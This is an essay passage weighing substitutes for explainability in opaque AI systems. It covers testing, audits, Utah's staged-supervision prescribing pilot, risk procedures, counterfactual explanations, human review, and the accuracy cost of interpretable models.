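Testing on representative cases gives patients the reliability figures they need for what Director calls higher-order consent. It also gives the clinic a standard for monitoring the network and gives the public a reason to trust it. The philosophical case for relying on proven accuracy depends on such tests, but the tests can miss a lot.

One problem with testing is that a representative sample contains very few rare cases. Suppose one patient in 5,000 has a melanoma without dark pigment. A test on 5,000 typical patients has a 37% chance of including no such melanoma, and would otherwise probably include only one or two. The network could miss all of them and still get an excellent score. Testers can collect rare cases on purpose, but only if they know which ones to look for.

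Testing can also miss problems that appear only when conditions change. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a network that had learned to respond to the word "portable" on X-ray images, a label for the type of machine. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to leave their beds, so the word could be a useful clue in one hospital and useless in another that uses portable machines for everyone. More testing at the first hospital would not have revealed this, but testing at the second, or a model that people could read, might have.

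A seller that runs its own tests may also leave out the patients its product handles worst. Rudin points out that companies can profit from predictions without being responsible for their quality. A prisoner might serve extra years because of a typing error in a risk score, while the company that sold the score loses nothing.

An outside auditor can test the network on cases the seller has never seen. A certificate spares patients from judging the evidence themselves, and the American survey about a rash suggests it would increase their trust. But an auditor paid by the seller has a reason to be lenient. The certificate also applies only to the version the auditor tested, and the developer might retrain the network a month later. Even a perfect audit would mainly help the doctor decide whether to use the network, not which of today's outputs to override.

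### Loosening supervision in Utah

Another approach is to introduce a system gradually and watch what happens. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), an article in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a pilot that Utah began on 5 October 2026, in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

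This lets Utah collect evidence from real patients without anyone explaining how the AI chooses. But if the AI's prescriptions caused a serious reaction in one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients had one. A physician who reviews a prescription also learns only whether she would have written it herself, not whether the patient's skin will be better in two months.

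These gaps are easier to accept because the list is short. An unsuitable cream will usually do no worse than irritate a patient's skin, and she can stop using it, but the same schedule would be reckless for chemotherapy.

Lean checks every proof, however many it has already accepted, while Utah's physicians check a smaller share of prescriptions as the pilot goes on. The physicians' growing confidence is in the AI's usual performance, and an unusual prescription issued after the 500th may reach a patient without any physician having looked at it.

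### When is a good record enough?

Prince and Savulescu argue in *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?* that an opaque medical system must be at least as accurate and reliable as doctors. They think this is not enough, and that at least one other consideration will probably also have to favour using the system. For example, the situation might be both urgent and serious, or a doctor might review the output and decide with the patient.

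Prince and Savulescu describe a woman who has had pelvic pain for ten years. A black box recommends a treatment that works for 70% of patients, while her doctor prefers one that has a 50% chance of working but that he can explain. They would let her choose, because after ten years without answers she might reasonably care more about relief or more about an explanation. Similarly, they say that an acne patient who has tried many treatments might prefer a slightly less accurate recommendation that comes with an explanation, and might be more likely to keep following it.

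They are more cautious about allocating livers, because that involves judging fairness as well as predicting survival. They want people to audit each allocation before anyone acts on it. At the other extreme, they would accept black boxes more readily for patients in remote areas who otherwise have little or no care, as long as those patients can ask a doctor to review the result.

This proposal's weakness is that the further consideration is easy to find, since almost any hospital can say that a doctor supervises its system. Most of the protection therefore comes from the accuracy requirement, and average accuracy can hide failures. Prince and Savulescu say a tool that fails for about half the population, such as women, isn't really as accurate as existing care. They don't say what follows if it fails for one patient in fifty. They rely on regulators and clinical trials to keep sellers honest,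 and suggest training staff to notice when a system's performance declines.

Allen and colleagues propose a more detailed procedure for hospitals:

1. Check that there is a reasonable scientific case for using the system. The evidence can come from its developers, from experts or from research outside medicine.
2. Look for ways it could fail in practice, such as patients unlike those in its training data, and try to prevent them.
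3. Weigh the likely harms against the benefits, and classify the system as minimal, moderate or high risk.
4. Match the supervision to the risk. Minimal-risk systems can go straight into use with monitoring, while the others need an ethics committee's approval, human oversight and a clinical study.
5. Check that the system is worth its cost, and ask for patients' consent if they will deal with it directly.

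None of these steps requires anyone to explain the system's outputs. Allen and colleagues apply the procedure to Consent-GPT, an imagined language model that talks to patients before surgery and seeks their consent. They consider it a moderate risk. Surgeons would review every patient's consent at first, and later perhaps only the difficult conversations that the model, a clinician or the patient had flagged. Reviewing only flagged conversations is weaker than Utah's weekly sample in one respect, because nobody will flag a mistake that the model states confidently and the patient believes.

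The third step also has a problem. Allen and colleagues multiply the probability of each outcome by its importance and by the uncertainty of the estimate, which they define as one divided by confidence. If a hospital has a confidence of 0.5 in its estimate of a harm, the harm counts double, which is sensible caution. But they use the same formula for benefits, so a benefit with weak evidence would count for more than one with strong evidence. Dividing benefits by uncertainty would correct this.

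The procedure handles changed conditions well, since it requires continued monitoring and lets a hospital move a system into a higher risk class. It handles rare cases less well. Allen and colleagues list diagnostic image analysis among their minimal-risk examples, although they warn that doctors who rely on it too much could miss rare conditions. The skin clinic might therefore adopt its network without an ethics review or a trial. The procedure also gives sellers a lot of influence, because developers can supply the initial evidence and the risk classes have no numerical boundaries. A hospital that badly wanted a product could convince itself that the product belongs in the lowest class.

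### "If your income had been £45,000"

Good test results do not show a refused applicant what to do next. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling her what would have changed the decision. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells her it would have lent to her if she had earned £45,000. They argue that such explanations can help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better one next time. The CJEU later said that this kind of explanation might be enough.

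Suppose the applicant has debts of £15,000. The bank's statement would be true under any of these four rules:

| The bank lends if | Accepted at £45,000? | Accepted if she instead pays off £5,000? | Accepted if she instead moves to another postcode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income is at least three times debts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Income minus debts is at least £30,000 | Yes | No | No |
| Income is at least £45,000 | Yes | No | No |
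| Income is at least £45,000 in her postcode or £25,000 elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |

The bank would refuse her at £44,999 and accept her at £45,000 under all four rules. She has a true and useful target, but she can't tell whether she could get the loan sooner by paying off debt, or whether the bank is penalising her neighbourhood. A neural network could be far more complicated than any of these rules and produce the same sentence.

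Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several counterfactuals when one is not enough. Vaassen's worry that the easiest change differs from person to person still applies, and Rudin adds that a customer may not know which is easiest for her until she tries. Each counterfactual also assumes that nothing else changes. If she reaches £45,000 by changing jobs, a network that counts time in the same job might refuse her again. The bank might also replace the network before she reaches the target, but it could solve that problem by promising to honour the target for two years. That promise would help her plan more than a readable rule that the bank could change at any time.

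A counterfactual can also help with consent. Mary wanted to know why a network gave her preferred hormonal treatment such low odds. Her doctor could run the network again with a record that showed no missed prescriptions. If the odds rose from 30% to 55%, Mary would know that the low figure depended heavily on an assumption about her behaviour, and she could consider whether it was true of her. A doctor overseeing the skin network could erase a pen mark from a photograph and see whether the result changed. But both checks depend on someone thinking of the right change to test.

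### Asking someone to look again

A right to human review gives people contestability, the ability to challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it. A reviewer who can examine the case herself doesn't need to understand the network. A counterfactual can also help. If a bank tells an applicant that it would have accepted her if she hadn't missed a payment in March, she can send a bank statement showing that she paid.

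But review helps only people who ask for it. Suppose the bank wrongly refuses 100 applicants, 20 of them appeal, and the reviewer corrects 15 of those refusals. The other 85 applicants still have no loan. People also rarely challenge good news, so if the network classifies a patient's melanoma as harmless, the patient probably won't ask for a review.

Appeals can also come too late. A patient who proves that she should have received a liver gains little if surgeons have already given it to someone else. Likewise, an appeal after an operation cannot repair the patient's consent to it, although a second opinion beforehand might help her decide. Being able to appeal can give people a reason to trust an institution if reviewers are willing to change decisions. The bank could publish how many appeals succeed, but a high figure might mean either that its reviewers are fair or that its network makes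 many mistakes.

### Do readable models cost accuracy?

An interpretable model would make some of these substitutes unnecessary, although it would still need testing. Critics usually object that interpretable models are less accurate. London argues that a blanket preference for simpler models in medicine is "a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits to patients make up for the lost accuracy. Rudin argues that interpretable models are often no less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts such as a person's age and number of arrests.

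Rudin's main example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Otherwise, it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If clerks entered each of 130 factors wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of defendants would have at least one mistake in their file.

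Anyone can also see that the short model predicts an arrest for every nineteen-year-old man, even one with no record, and can object to that. Loomis, by contrast, could not find out how COMPAS used his sex. But Rudin thinks COMPAS is secret rather than complicated, which would make it a poor test of whether complexity improves accuracy.

Rudin also argues on theoretical grounds that many different models usually fit a limited set of data about equally well, and that a large collection of good models probably includes a simple one. This hypothesis is unproven. Within a formal framework for building simple classifiers, Agarwal showed that a more complex classifier can always improve on a simple one in both fairness and accuracy. Both claims can be true, because the improvement might be tiny.

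Measurements suggest that simpler models often predict nearly as well as opaque ones. Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2024), in *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, used school grades to predict which Danish students would finish their degrees. Given one student who finished and one who didn't, a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, ranked the right one higher 69.6% of the time. Logistic regression, a much simpler method based on a weighted sum, did so 68.5% of the time, and ranking students by their average grade and course did so at most 64.6% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore came from moving to logistic regression, and the transformer added about one more correct ranking per hundred pairs.

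Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple*, compared opaque and interpretable models on data about Portuguese school pupils and American house prices. On both, the best opaque model classified 89% of cases correctly and the best interpretable one 88%. But on the house data, the gap was larger by another measure. If tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses and wanted the expensive ones, 85% of the opaque model's top choices would have been right, compared with 78% for the best interpretable model.

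The case for interpretable models is harder to make for images. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz point out that nobody has proved that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, but that Rudin's case is confined to structured data. They describe a partly interpretable network that compares areas of a mammogram with typical examples and is nearly as accurate as the best available models. They also consider AlphaFold a case where accurate prediction clearly matters more than a readable model. The skin clinic might therefore have to accept a few more missed melanomas to use a model its doctors could follow.

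Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) argue in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that choosing a less accurate but interpretable model could still be good for patients, because the benefit depends on what doctors do with the outputs. Suppose an opaque network detects 95 of every 100 melanomas and an interpretable model detects 92. If doctors dismiss 10% of the network's correct warnings but only 2% of the interpretable model's, they will act on about 86 melanomas with the network and 90 with the interpretable model.

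That is possible, but a clinic would have to show that its doctors behave this way. In the experiments on pricing flats, people followed a readable model no more closely than an opaque one. Hatherley and colleagues reject only a blanket preference for accuracy and accept that black boxes could greatly benefit medicine.

Readability also doesn't guarantee understanding. Bell and colleagues tested 168 people who worked in education and 168 in property. Participants predicted the outputs of interpretable models no better than those of opaque ones, and found the interpretable models more confusing. But they spent only about ten minutes on the survey, and even those with an opaque model saw which features most influenced its predictions. The study is therefore weak evidence about people who use the same model every day.

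Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Under such a law, a skin clinic choosing between the two equally accurate classifiers would have to use the scoring rule. A weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task. The clinic could then see how many more melanomas it would miss with an interpretable model. The network's seller would have an incentive to choose a weak model for the comparison, so someone else should build it.
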